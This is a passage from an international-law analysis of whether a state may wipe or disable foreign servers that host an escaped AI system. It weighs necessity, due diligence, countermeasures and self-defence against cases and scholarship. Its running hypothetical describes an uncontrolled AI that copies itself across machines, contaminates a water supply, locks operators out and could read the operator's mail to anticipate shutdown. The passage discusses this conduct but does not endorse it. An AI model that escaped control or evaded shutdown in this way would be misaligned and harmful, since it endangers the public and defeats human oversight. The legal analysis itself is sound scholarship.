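Arimatsu and Schmitt's account also supports an argument by elimination. Applied to State A, it runs as follows:

1. Wiping the machines breaches an obligation that A owes to B.
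2. B has not consented.
3. B has committed no wrong, so A cannot take countermeasures.
4. The AI system's conduct is not an armed attack, so A cannot act in self-defence.
5. Force majeure and distress do not cover a deliberate operation to protect a whole population.
6. Necessity is therefore the only ground left.

A's action may not be a breach. If Britain is right about sovereignty, or if New Zealand's exception applies, there is no breach and A does not need a legal ground for acting.

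B has its own reasons to want a dangerous AI system off its territory, and it might well consent within an hour of being asked. Necessity therefore matters mainly when A cannot reach B in time, or when B refuses. B would often be at fault for refusing, but not always. According to the Tallinn experts, as Arimatsu and Schmitt report, a state does not breach due diligence if it lacks the means to stop an operation, and it has no obligation to accept help. A poor country that cannot remove the copies itself and will not let A's cyber agency in could therefore remain blameless. A would need the plea most in that case, because it would have asked for consent and been refused.

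Whether B has committed a wrong depends on how much the law requires of a host state. Some governments doubt that a duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. Israel, for example, sees too little state practice to support one. These doubts make necessity more important, because the fewer duties B has, the less likely A will be entitled to take countermeasures against it.

The claim that there has been no armed attack is strongest for the payment system and weakest for the water supply. The International Court of Justice reserved the term for the "most grave" uses of force, and as of 2021 only France had openly said that an operation causing no destruction or injury could qualify. Contaminating water and killing hundreds of people would more plausibly qualify. Even then, A would have to explain how an armed attack can come from software that no state or group controls, and why self-defence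 permits A to act on the territory of a state that did not attack it. Both points are controversial, so A might want to plead necessity as well. It is therefore less certain that self-defence can be ruled out in the worst cases, where A is most likely to act.

The argument also leaves out the UN Security Council, which can authorise measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the Council might not act within the hours A has. But if it could act in time, wiping the machines on its own authority would no longer be A's only way to protect itself.

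A larger weakness is that the conclusion does not show that A may act. International law does not give every endangered state a lawful response. If A has no other ground and does not meet the conditions of Article 25, its act is unlawful. Ruling out the other grounds shows which plea A would have to make, but A would still have to prove it.

### How strict "only way" is

States that have pleaded necessity before international courts and tribunals have usually failed, most often because the court saw another way out. Lahmann collects the main cases. Hungary stopped work on dams it was building under a treaty, for fear of environmental damage, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice was not persuaded that this was the only means available. The Court raised the same objection to Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory in 2004. Guinea lost before the International Tribunal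 for the Law of the Sea in 1999 after extending its customs laws to part of its exclusive economic zone to tax fuel sold to fishing vessels. In *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007), an investment tribunal considering measures taken in an economic crisis observed that there are "always many approaches" to such crises. In Lahmann's view, courts have deliberately made the requirement that no other means be available so strict that a successful plea is virtually impossible, in order to prevent abuse.

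The scholars Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, whose criticism Lahmann discusses, think this goes too far. A government in an economic crisis needs a combination of measures, and none of them will ever be the only way. Judges also know how the crisis ended and can easily identify an alternative that the government could not have recognised at the time.

Lahmann thinks that the first criticism applies less to cyber incidents, which usually have a single source and few possible remedies. That is true of 300 machines in one building, but less so if the AI system also runs on thousands of household devices in twenty countries. Wiping the machines in B would then be one measure among many, and a tribunal could ask A why it needed that one. The problem of hindsight remains in either case, because A has to decide quickly.

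Lahmann proposes that a state prepare an emergency plan with increasingly intrusive steps. The state would first disconnect the affected parts of its own network, patch the weaknesses and restore backups. Before entering anyone else's systems, it would normally notify the host state, unless there were strong signs that this would be useless or counterproductive. Active measures abroad would come last. A state that openly followed such a plan should get the benefit of the doubt, even if a later investigation found that a milder measure would have worked. The proposal is not settled law, but it gives A a practical way to show that it had run out of alternatives.

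Most of the Tallinn experts think that if another state offers lawful help that would end the danger, A must accept it rather than plead necessity. A minority would consider only A's own capabilities. State C may be able to offer the most useful help, because the developer knows how its system works and might know how to stop it.

A may also lack the technical means to wipe the machines itself. In Lahmann's pipeline scenario, Norway does not have the code to enter the server, but the United States does. Lahmann argues that the United States could not carry out the operation on Norway's behalf, because only the state in danger can plead necessity. Whether the United States could give Norway the code depends partly on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse, which is unsettled. Lahmann leans slightly towards allowing the help, but warns that it is hard to draw the line between assisting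 an operation and conducting it.

### Wiping the 300 machines

Suppose that A chooses the remote wipe and leaves the building's power supply alone, and that it can prove the danger and did not contribute to it. The remaining issues are whether an essential interest is at stake, whether A has another way to protect it, and how much the wipe would harm B.

A could almost certainly show that its water supply is an essential interest. Germany suggests that an interest can qualify because of the infrastructure's importance to the state as a whole or because of the kind of harm threatened, and that serious physical harm to citizens is always enough. Water meets both tests. Payments are less certain, because the test is objective and depends on the country. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a port, which may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea but not to one that uses overland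 routes. Similarly, electronic payments matter more where people have stopped using cash. Officially listing the payment system as critical infrastructure would support A's case but not decide it.

A is most likely to fail the condition that there be no other way to protect the water. It could disconnect the water controls from the internet and have staff operate the valves by hand, or block traffic from the 300 machines. It could ask the data-centre operator to suspend the customer's account, which the company might do voluntarily, or telephone B's government. Each of these is lawful, and A cannot reject them because of cost or inconvenience. Nothing in the invented case rules them out, so A's plea would fail without further facts, for example that manual operation cannot keep the water safe, that the copies keep changing the route of their traffic, and that neither the operator nor B has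 answered in the few hours available. The wipe must also have a reasonable prospect of success. Arimatsu and Schmitt do not require certainty, but if the copies could move to another data centre within minutes, the wipe would hardly count as a way to protect the water.

The harm to B's essential interests is small if the machines run only the AI system. The operator loses some rental income and has to reinstall software, but nobody in B loses a service they depend on. B could reply that its territorial integrity is an essential interest, and Schaller includes it among the interests that might qualify. But the impairment must be serious, and it is hard to describe a brief entry into 300 machines as serious. If every unauthorised entry counted as serious, no state could plead necessity for an operation on another state's territory, and Norway's position would make no sense. A therefore meets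 this condition, provided the wipe does not spread.

### If the machines also run a hospital network

A single physical machine can serve several customers at once. Suppose the 300 machines also hold the patient records and prescription systems of a hospital network in B, and A's tool erases everything on them. All other facts remain the same, including the danger to A's water and the lack of any other way to stop it.

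A's plea now fails. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider health care an essential interest of every state, and A can hardly deny this while relying on its own population's need for water. Suddenly losing access to records of what drugs patients are taking is more than an inconvenience for hospitals. On Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading, the plea fails even if many more of A's own people are at risk, because the two states' interests are no longer compared once the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state. If it is doubtful whether the impairment is serious, they would decide against A.

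Schaller doubted in 2017 that state practice supports this condition as custom, which might give A an argument. That argument has since become weaker, because the Dutch, French and Czech statements all include a version of the condition. Norway's wording is slightly more favourable to A, since it refers to setting aside obligations "of lesser weight or urgency", which could suggest a comparison. But a duty not to disable another country's hospitals is unlikely to count as an obligation of lesser weight.

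A would gain little by arguing that it did not know about the hospitals. Article 25 concerns the act's effect on the other state, and a state that erased 300 machines in a commercial data centre without checking what else they held could hardly claim to have weighed the competing interests reasonably.

A could avoid the problem with a more precise operation. If the copies run in separate virtual machines, which divide one physical machine between customers, A might be able to shut those down and leave the hospitals' systems running. It might also have time to warn the hospitals so they could switch to backups. If the hospitals then lost only their appointment bookings for an afternoon, the impairment would probably not be serious. But if A cannot separate the copies from the hospitals' systems, it needs B's consent or a different legal ground. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that a state may harm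 another's essential interests only if that state has committed a wrong that permits countermeasures or there has been an armed attack.

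## The view that the host has duties of its own

State A depends on necessity only while State B has broken no duty of its own. Lawyers who stress the host's obligations think this period is usually short. On their view, B starts out blameless, but once it knows what is running on the 300 machines, it must take reasonable steps to stop the AI system. If B takes none, it commits a wrong, and A may be able to use countermeasures.

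Schmitt and Watts (2016), in *Beyond State-Centrism*, explain how a victim state can respond when the attackers are private hackers. It cannot take countermeasures against the hackers, because only states commit internationally wrongful acts. But a host that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act of its own. The victim may respond by breaking a different obligation, such as its duty to respect the host's sovereignty. The standard example is hacking back into the machines the hackers are using. The argument extends easily to an AI system, because the wrong is the host's inaction, regardless of what it failed to stop.

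### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

The best-known authority for the host's duty is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait off Corfu, killing sailors. The Court never established who had laid the mines. Britain hardly tried to show that Albania had. It mainly claimed that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak for so grave a charge. Britain won on its fallback argument that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

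The Court held that a state's control of its territory, such as Albania's control of its waters, does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because exclusive control often keeps the victim from obtaining direct evidence, the victim may rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt". A state asked for an explanation also cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It must, up to a point, say what it did to find out.

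Albania's own conduct counted heavily against it. It had kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested strongly about British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece did. The Court also considered what the coastguards could see. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours within view of lookout posts. When court-appointed experts had a blacked-out motor ship sail past one post on a moonless night, observers there saw and heard it clearly.

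The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had therefore breached every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights, and it owed compensation. The judges accepted that Albania might have had no time to alert shipping in general if the mines had been laid only the night before. But its lookouts reported the British warships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn the ships.

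It would be harder to infer that B knew about its 300 machines. A government has no lookouts in a commercial data centre, where an AI system's activity can look like that of a busy customer. The inference would be stronger against a government that filters and records most of the traffic crossing its borders, much as Albania's close watch counted against Albania. If B later protested loudly about A's entry but showed no interest in what had been running on the machines, a court might well draw the same conclusion that was drawn from Albania's protests.

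The judgment is less helpful to A on what a victim may do next. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the minefield in Albanian waters without permission. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had breached its own duty, and it rejected Britain's defence of self-help. The Court did not apply the modern rules on countermeasures or necessity, so the ruling does not decide A's case, but it does show that a host's breach does not give a victim a general right to enter the host's territory.

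### How much the host must know and do

Lawyers disagree about whether B must actually know of the AI system or whether constructive knowledge, meaning that B should have known, is enough. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) holds that it is enough. The Corfu judgment leaves room for this view, because the Court refused only to presume constructive knowledge from territorial control alone. However, the Court did not have to rely on constructive knowledge, since it found that Albania actually knew.

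The answer could decide whether B is at fault before A contacts it. Suppose the copies rented the machines with a stolen login, and the login's owner complained to B's police a week earlier. B's government might not have known what was on the machines, but A could argue that the police would have found out if they had investigated competently. The data-centre company's suspicions would be weaker evidence, because a private company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to the government.

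Scholars also disagree about whether B must look for such systems before anyone complains. Schmitt and Watts report disagreement about whether due diligence includes a duty to prevent misuse, and they favor the view that a host need only stop operations that are under way or imminent. Coco and Dias include prevention, and they expect a state to acquire at least the minimum government machinery it needs to act. Even that falls well short of checking every customer. A real duty to monitor would have a serious drawback, because a government could hardly know what was running on every rented machine without inspecting what large numbers of ordinary customers were doing.

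The duty is also limited to what the host can do. Coco and Dias measure a state's conduct by what is reasonable for a state with its capacity. In an example from Schmitt and Watts, a host could end a hostile operation only by shutting down large parts of its national network, and it may take that damage into account in deciding whether to act. Disconnecting 300 machines in one building is far less drastic, but stopping copies spread across household devices all over B might be as drastic as the shutdown in that example. Because the duty requires minimum machinery, a rich state that has neglected to set up any incident-response team cannot use the lack of one as an excuse.

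It is also unclear whether software can commit "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Schmitt and Watts say that only states can violate sovereignty, so a private operation cannot, however destructive it is. If the duty covered only violations of sovereignty, B would have no duty to stop an AI system that no state controls. Coco and Dias avoid this result by reading the duty to include acts that are not attributable to any state. Their reading fits the Corfu case better, since the Court held Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines.

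### Governments that doubt the duty

Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have all described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. Israel sees too little state practice to support one. The United Kingdom and the United States expressed similar doubts in their 2021 contributions to a UN compendium of national views. Britain relied on such a duty when it won the Corfu case, but a government can accept the rule for mines and still deny that states have extended it to computer networks.

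Schmitt and Watts treat a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts as affirming the duty. But the sentence they quote, that states "should not knowingly allow" such use of their territory, is worded as a recommendation. It also covers only "internationally wrongful acts", so it may not apply to an AI system that acts for no state.

If the sceptics are right, B can ignore A's warning without breaching due diligence. A may then have no right to take countermeasures, even if it finds B's conduct outrageous.

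### What due diligence means for AI

Coco and Dias wrote their chapter in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. They apply two general duties to AI, the Corfu rule and the no-harm principle. The no-harm principle requires a state to prevent and redress significant harm that crosses its borders, even when the activity causing it is lawful. A known risk is enough to trigger this duty, and a state is expected to keep up with scientific developments that reveal such risks. B would therefore find it harder to rely on ignorance, especially after the incidents of 2026.

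The no-harm principle would still be of little use to A on the night of the emergency. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches it only once the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. A would have to decide whether to wipe the machines long before B could fail to pay. The principle might support a claim for money later, but it does not support a countermeasure until there is a breach. Its reach is also uncertain. The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only physical uses of territory and physical effects, although Coco and Dias argue that practice extends the principle to some other losses, such as lost revenue.

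Most of Coco and Dias's examples involve someone who chooses to deploy an AI system while a government lets it happen. In one, a state allows companies to use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognise. They propose precautions such as impact assessments, testing and continued human oversight, which State C could require of the developer. B has no dealings with the developer and did not know that the system had arrived, so their argument is much stronger against the home state than against the host.

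*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a 2025 Just Security post by the Partnership on AI, has a similar emphasis. It says that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory, and that this duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. It would stretch the word "allow" to say that B allowed the deployment by letting companies rent machines to strangers. The post also acknowledges a gap, because states usually answer for foreseeable harm and agents may behave unpredictably. By late 2026 a government could foresee that agents would sometimes escape control, but not that they would turn up in a particular building.

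The German international lawyer Silja Vöneky goes further in a September 2026 Sonntagsblatt interview, *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, arguing that human rights law obliges states to examine and reduce massive AI risks even when their probability is low or unclear. She means regulation in advance, and she wants governments to negotiate treaties on it. She also considers it unsettled whether the company, the state or both should pay when an AI system causes serious damage across borders. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. None of this gives B a clear duty to have found the 300 machines itself, so B's position depends mostly on what it does after A tells it about them.

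### From the telephone call onwards

Suppose A's cyber agency traces the attack at 02:00 and calls its counterpart in B at 03:00 with the addresses of the machines, the rental account and a log of the commands that reached A's pumping stations. B is blameless until the call, which gives it a specific allegation it can check. A's legal ground then depends on B's response.

| B's response | B's status | A's legal ground for entering the machines |
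|---|---|---|
| None yet, because A has not called | Blameless | Necessity, if there is no time to call |
| Consents to A's operation | Blameless | Consent, within any limits B sets |
| Shuts down the machines itself | Blameless | None, and A no longer needs one |
| Is able to act, but refuses to act or let A in | In breach, if due diligence binds B | Countermeasures, with necessity as an alternative |
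| Is unable to act, but accepts A's help | Blameless | Consent |
| Is unable to act and does not consent | Blameless | Necessity |

Every row that names necessity applies only if A meets the other conditions of Article 25. Consent is simpler, but B can restrict it, for example by allowing A to disconnect the machines but not erase them. If A erases them anyway, it needs another legal ground.

A host may also act too slowly without being at fault. If B's engineers start at once but need six hours, while A's water will become unsafe in two, B has done what due diligence requires. B has committed no wrong for A to respond to, so A would have to rely on necessity.

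A refusal puts B in a much worse position, though not every refusal is a breach. B may check the machines, find no sign of the copies and ask A for better evidence. Since due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts, B could be mistaken and still have complied. A flat refusal to look is harder to defend, because under the Corfu judgment B cannot answer a request for an explanation just by saying that it knows nothing.

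Even after an unjustified refusal, a countermeasure is an awkward legal basis for the wipe. Schmitt and Watts say that A's response must be proportionate to B's breach of due diligence, not to the damage the AI system is causing. Shutting down only the copies would probably meet that test, because B should have done roughly that itself, but destroying the building's power supply probably would not. A countermeasure is also supposed to press B to comply, and the wipe does B's job for it instead. Suspending a trade agreement would fit the definition better, but it would not protect the water. A would be wise to plead necessity as well, since that plea remains available when the host is at fault.

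The case of a willing host that cannot help is clearer. Suppose the copies have locked the operator out of its control software, and B's small incident-response team cannot get back in. B explains this to A within the hour and keeps trying. The harm to A continues, but B has done what it reasonably could, so it has breached no duty and A cannot take countermeasures against it. If B invites A in, A can act with B's consent. If B's law requires parliamentary approval for a foreign operation and parliament cannot meet that night, A can rely only on necessity. Schmitt and Watts, like Arimatsu and Schmitt, treat necessity as available against a host that has breached no duty. The unwilling or unable doctrine in the law of self-defence, by contrast, groups such a host with one that refuses to help.

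B might also fail to answer. Silence is not consent, and whether it is a breach depends on how long it lasts. The two hours in the Corfu case are a poor guide, because Albania already knew about the mines and only had to send a warning. B has to find the machines, check A's claim and give instructions to a private company. A court would probably allow B more than two hours, but probably not several days while a city has no safe water.

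### Why a state might not call first

State A gives up some freedom of action if it contacts the host, state B, before acting. If B promises to switch off the machines in time, A can no longer plead necessity. B may also demand evidence that A would prefer to keep secret, or refuse to help. If A says nothing, B remains blameless, but A can still plead necessity. A government that has already decided to act therefore has a reason to wipe the machines first and explain later.

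Article 25 discourages this, because A must ask for help when there is time. But few such disputes are likely to reach a court, and A can usually claim that it had no time. If only actual knowledge counts, B has a matching incentive to stay ignorant, because it is safer when its officials do not look too closely and nobody answers the emergency number. Recognising constructive knowledge, meaning what B should have known, would weaken that incentive.

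The most serious objection to requiring notice is the delay. A might need an hour to reach an official with the necessary authority, and B might need several more to check the claim. If the copies can move to new machines in minutes, they could be gone before A gets permission to wipe the old ones. The news might also leak, even to the AI system itself if the message is passed on to the data centre by email and the system can read the operator's mail.

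These reasons justify a short wait for an answer better than they justify not calling at all. A can telephone B, continue its preparations and go ahead if B has not responded by the last safe moment. It can identify the machines without revealing how it found them and ask B to keep the information off the affected network. Even ten minutes' warning might let B alert a hospital whose records are on the same machines. Lahmann's exception for notice that would be useless or counterproductive can cover the remaining cases, such as when the harm is only seconds away or there is strong evidence that B's own officials are protecting the system.

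A call also helps A if B does nothing, because a record of the call shows what B learned about the problem and when. Without a call, A would depend on circumstantial evidence of B's knowledge, like the lookout posts and the experts' night-time test in the Corfu case.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are building one means of giving such notice. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement but referred to "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

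The channel would serve partly to prevent misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the Straits Times, wrote in November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state that wiped servers abroad without warning would create the same doubt. The law professor Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026) that emergency safeguards of this kind may be the minimum common ground while wider regulation takes years.

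The announced purpose only partly matches A's needs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a warning would come from the system's home state. It would fit if an American system escaped onto Chinese servers, and the United States could use the same call to ask China to disconnect those servers. It fits less well if the United States finds another country's system on Chinese servers, or one whose developer it cannot identify.

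As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Who answers matters to A, because alerting an official who can only pass on messages may give B knowledge of the danger, but that official has no authority to give A valid consent.

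## The view that self-defence governs, and whether necessity can justify force

Suppose State A has telephoned State B, nobody with authority has answered, and the remote wipe has failed because the copies locked A's operators out. A still has its second option, destroying the building's power supply. It could use a drone, or send commands that make the transformers and backup batteries burn out. Either way, A breaks equipment on B's territory and cuts off every other customer in the data centre.

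This is almost certainly a use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and the International Court of Justice has held that the ban applies "regardless of the weapons employed", so it covers code as well as explosives. Schmitt and Watts think a state clearly uses force when its cyber operation physically damages private computer infrastructure in another country. The Charter's two exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers who think self-defence governs the case therefore hold that A must either show a right of self-defence or leave the power supply alone.

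### Force in a country that did not attack

B's government has attacked nobody, so A needs a reason for using force on B's territory, and the unwilling or unable doctrine offers one. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) defines the doctrine as allowing a state to use force against a non-state actor in another country without that country's consent. The actor must have carried out an armed attack, and the host country must be unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a state, such as a terrorist organisation.

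States have used this reasoning against armed groups. South Africa used it in 1980 for its action against fighters based in Zambia, Israel in 1981 for its attacks on the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon, and the United States after it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Turkey's letter to the UN in 1996 comes closest to the case of a host that cannot help. Turkey argued that it could not stand idle while a group attacked it from northern Iraq, parts of which the Iraqi government did not control. Iraq had condemned the Turkish operations. Terranova counts all four as invocations of the doctrine, though some were only implicit.

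The doctrine's standing in cyberspace is doubtful. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, finds that only a limited number of states and scholars support it and notes that France explicitly rejects it for cyber operations. A majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts, however, accept it. O'Meara concludes that it is still a proposal, which state practice may or may not turn into law, and that a government would take a legal risk by relying on it.

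Defenders usually argue that the necessity of self-defence temporarily excuses the infringement of the host's rights. "Necessity" here means the limit in the law of self-defence that allows a state to use force only if nothing milder would stop the attack, not the plea in Article 25. Defenders derive a permission from that limit by arguing that if the victim can stop the attack only on the host's soil, and the host will not or cannot stop it, then force there is necessary and the host must tolerate it. They add that the victim is using force against the attackers, not the host.

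Ashley Deeks, whose work Terranova summarises, traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which the Hague Conventions of 1907 partly codified. A neutral country had to stop warring states from using its territory. If it failed, the side harmed by that use could sometimes act to stop it.

Both explanations are weaker when the host is blameless. A rule that limits what a state may do to its attacker does not obviously give it rights against another state. Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers lawful self-defence, but the International Law Commission's commentary deals mainly with the attacker and leaves open how self-defence affects third states. The neutrality argument is strongest when the host has failed in a duty, but B may have done everything it could. It is also hard to maintain that A is acting only against the AI system when A destroys B's transformers and cuts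 off service to the building's other customers.

The doctrine also fits badly when the host government knows nothing about the system. B is not unwilling, because nobody has asked it to act. Nor has anybody found out whether it is able. The factors that Terranova collects for judging a host's ability include its record of due diligence, earlier border conflicts with armed groups, its response to previous attacks and its resources. Most of these assume a history of trouble, which A and B do not have. In practice A would have to call B first or show that a call could not have helped, much as it would under Article 25.

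Terranova would remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine where AI is involved. Poor countries are the least likely to be able to stop attacks with AI weapons, so the present doctrine would expose them most to foreign force. Terranova is writing about armed groups that use AI, but the argument applies equally to a system that nobody controls. A host that is unwilling to act has often broken a duty, whereas one that is truly unable has not, so the change would mean that A could almost never rely on self-defence against a blameless B and would need another legal ground.

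Even a state that accepts the doctrine would have trouble justifying the destruction of the power supply. On O'Meara's account, force must be a last resort, so A may not use it if firewalls, patches or a cyber operation below the level of force would reliably stop the attack. A must also direct its force at the source of the attack, and only at military targets connected with it. The source is the 300 machines, but the transformer that powers them also powers everyone else in the building and is hard to classify as a military target.

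A must also identify the author of the attack. O'Meara holds that a state that cannot identify the author may not use force in self-defence, even if the attack is real. He is thinking of hackers who disguise their location or identity. A's problem is different, because its engineers might know the address of every machine and still have no person, group or government to name.

### Whether undirected software can commit an armed attack

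Article 51 of the Charter recognises the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", without specifying who must carry out the attack. According to Schmitt and Watts, the Security Council, regional organisations and many states treated the United States as entitled to defend itself after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, although al-Qaeda had not acted for any state. If a group acting for no state can commit an armed attack, A could argue that only the attack's scale and effects matter, not the attacker's identity.

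This argument gets some support from the way lawyers assess cyber operations, which is to ask whether the scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional force. If a change in the chemical dosing at a waterworks kills hundreds of people, the effects are the same whether a soldier, a criminal or a program made the change. The Charter also does not mention intention. If foreign artillery shells a town by mistake, nobody would expect the town's government to establish the gunners' intentions before it responds. On this reasoning, it should not matter that software has no intentions a court would recognise. It would also be strange if A had fewer rights against an AI system than against a terrorist group that did less damage.

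The opposing argument starts from the ordinary meaning of "attack" as something that somebody does. A flood can kill more people than an army, but nobody thinks its victims may bomb a dam upstream in self-defence. An AI system that no human directs has no legal personality and owes no duties under international law, so legally it may be closer to the flood than to al-Qaeda. A could answer that, unlike a flood, the system picks out pumping stations and moves to another machine when an engineer shuts it out. That is a good reason for A to want the powers it would have against an attacker, but it does not show that the harm has an author, which O'Meara's account of self-defence requires.

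The point about intention is also limited. It applies when a state or a group uses AI as a weapon, because whoever launched the weapon carried out the attack, whatever errors the machine made, but it helps little when nobody launched anything. The International Court of Justice has also considered intention. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States relied on missile and mine attacks on shipping in the Gulf, and the Court noted the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed them specifically at the United States.

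A would therefore have to win two disputes. The first is whether a non-state group can commit an armed attack at all. O'Meara describes this as unresolved, though he thinks practice is moving towards accepting that such a group can. The second is whether a rule covering groups that act without a state's direction would extend to software that no group directs.

The harm must also be serious enough to count as an armed attack. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Schmitt and Watts report that the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual all considered it a use of force, but only some thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. The United States does not recognise this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. Most other states follow the International Court of Justice in reserving the right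 for the gravest uses of force.

A might argue that many smaller incidents together amount to an armed attack. O'Meara finds some support for treating a series of connected cyberattacks from one source as a single armed attack, though the law is not settled. This could help A if each copy caused only short outages. But A would have to explain why copies on different machines, perhaps no longer in contact with one another, count as one source.

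If hundreds of people had died, A's government would probably claim self-defence anyway, and its allies might well support it. If the only harm were a week of failed card payments, it would have hardly any case for self-defence.

### The raid on the *Caroline*

The most famous precedent for self-defence may really be a precedent for necessity. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States, which had not attacked Britain. They destroyed the *Caroline*, an American-owned steamer that had been carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada.

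Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers have quoted those words ever since as a test for self-defence. An older study, *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory*, lists the case among those in which states pleaded self-defence and necessity, and treats Webster's letter as stating the doctrine of self-defence. The International Law Commission disagrees, writing in its commentary on Article 25 that the incident "really involved the plea of necessity".

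That reading helps A, because the facts are close to its own. Britain entered the territory of a state with which it was at peace and destroyed private property there to stop private individuals from endangering Canada. The dispute ended in 1842, when the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, defended the raid but regretted that Britain had neither explained it nor apologised for it at once. But the raid took place in 1837, when no general ban on force existed, so neither government had to consider whether necessity could override one.

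### Article 26 and the ban on force

A cannot avoid that question today. Under Article 26, no circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, necessity cannot excuse destroying B's power supply, however many lives are at stake.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the ban on force is peremptory. When the Commission drafted the law of treaties in 1966, it described the Charter's prohibition of force as a conspicuous example of a peremptory rule, and the International Court of Justice quoted that description in 1986. But the Commission's 2001 list of clearly accepted peremptory norms uses the narrower term "aggression", which suggests an invasion or a bombing campaign. If only aggression is peremptory, Article 26 does not by itself exclude necessity as a justification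 for a smaller use of force.

A still faces a second obstacle, because the Commission's commentary on Article 25 says that the plea of necessity is not intended to cover conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and it specifically mentions the rules on force. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, while the Articles deal with what follows from a breach. The primary rules on force have their own exceptions for emergencies, which are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. On this reading, A cannot use necessity to add a third. The Commission acknowledges that states have occasionally pleaded necessity for military action abroad. Belgium did so in 1960 for its intervention in the Congo, but the Security Council did not discuss the matter in those terms.

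Scholars who argue that necessity can justify a narrow class of minor uses of force can draw on Roberto Ago's 1980 work for the Commission. Ago distinguished aggression from short, limited incursions into another state's territory, such as pursuing an armed band across a border, rescuing people in danger, or removing a source of trouble that threatens to spread. In these cases the danger comes from the host state's territory, the host is unwilling or unable to deal with it, and the acting state does no more than end it. The Commission left it to other UN bodies to decide whether the Charter allowed such actions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records disagreement among its experts on the point.

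Ago's description fits State A well, since A wants to remove a source of trouble in B and then leave. But the Commission left open whether necessity covers such cases, and states have not accepted a rule that it does. Governments that endorse necessity in cyberspace have not clearly extended it to force, and France's condition that the measures be peaceful would rule out destroying the power supply. A would also have to show that cutting off the building's other customers did not seriously impair an essential interest of B. As the law stands, A should assume that necessity does not cover this option. If self-defence fails as well, A has no lawful way to destroy the power supply without B's consent or the Security Council's authority.

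### A wipe that ruins the hardware

A remote wipe can also amount to force. Suppose A's tool overwrites the firmware, the built-in software a machine needs to start, so that technicians have to replace the circuit boards. The 300 machines are then as useless as if A had smashed them. On Schmitt and Watts's view, this is a use of force because it does physical damage or something equivalent.

Their view may apply even to an ordinary wipe. They think it reasonable to count a loss of functionality as damage. In their discussion of sovereignty, they treat a system as having lost its functionality if somebody must replace components or reinstall the operating system. The data centre would have to reinstall the operating system after A erased the machines. If that made the wipe a use of force, and necessity could not excuse force, the plea would fail in the case where its supporters most want it.

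Schmitt and Watts concede that the threshold for force is highly uncertain. The factors they draw from the Tallinn Manual include how severe and direct the effects are, how invasive the operation is and whether it has a military character. Erasing a rented machine causes only a minor loss, and many governments would probably hesitate to call it force. It would be harder to deny that ruining three hundred circuit boards is force. But that would also be the best candidate for the narrow class of minor force, because nobody is hurt, the hardware is replaceable and A can pay for it. A could avoid the argument by pausing or disconnecting the copies, if that would work.

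### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

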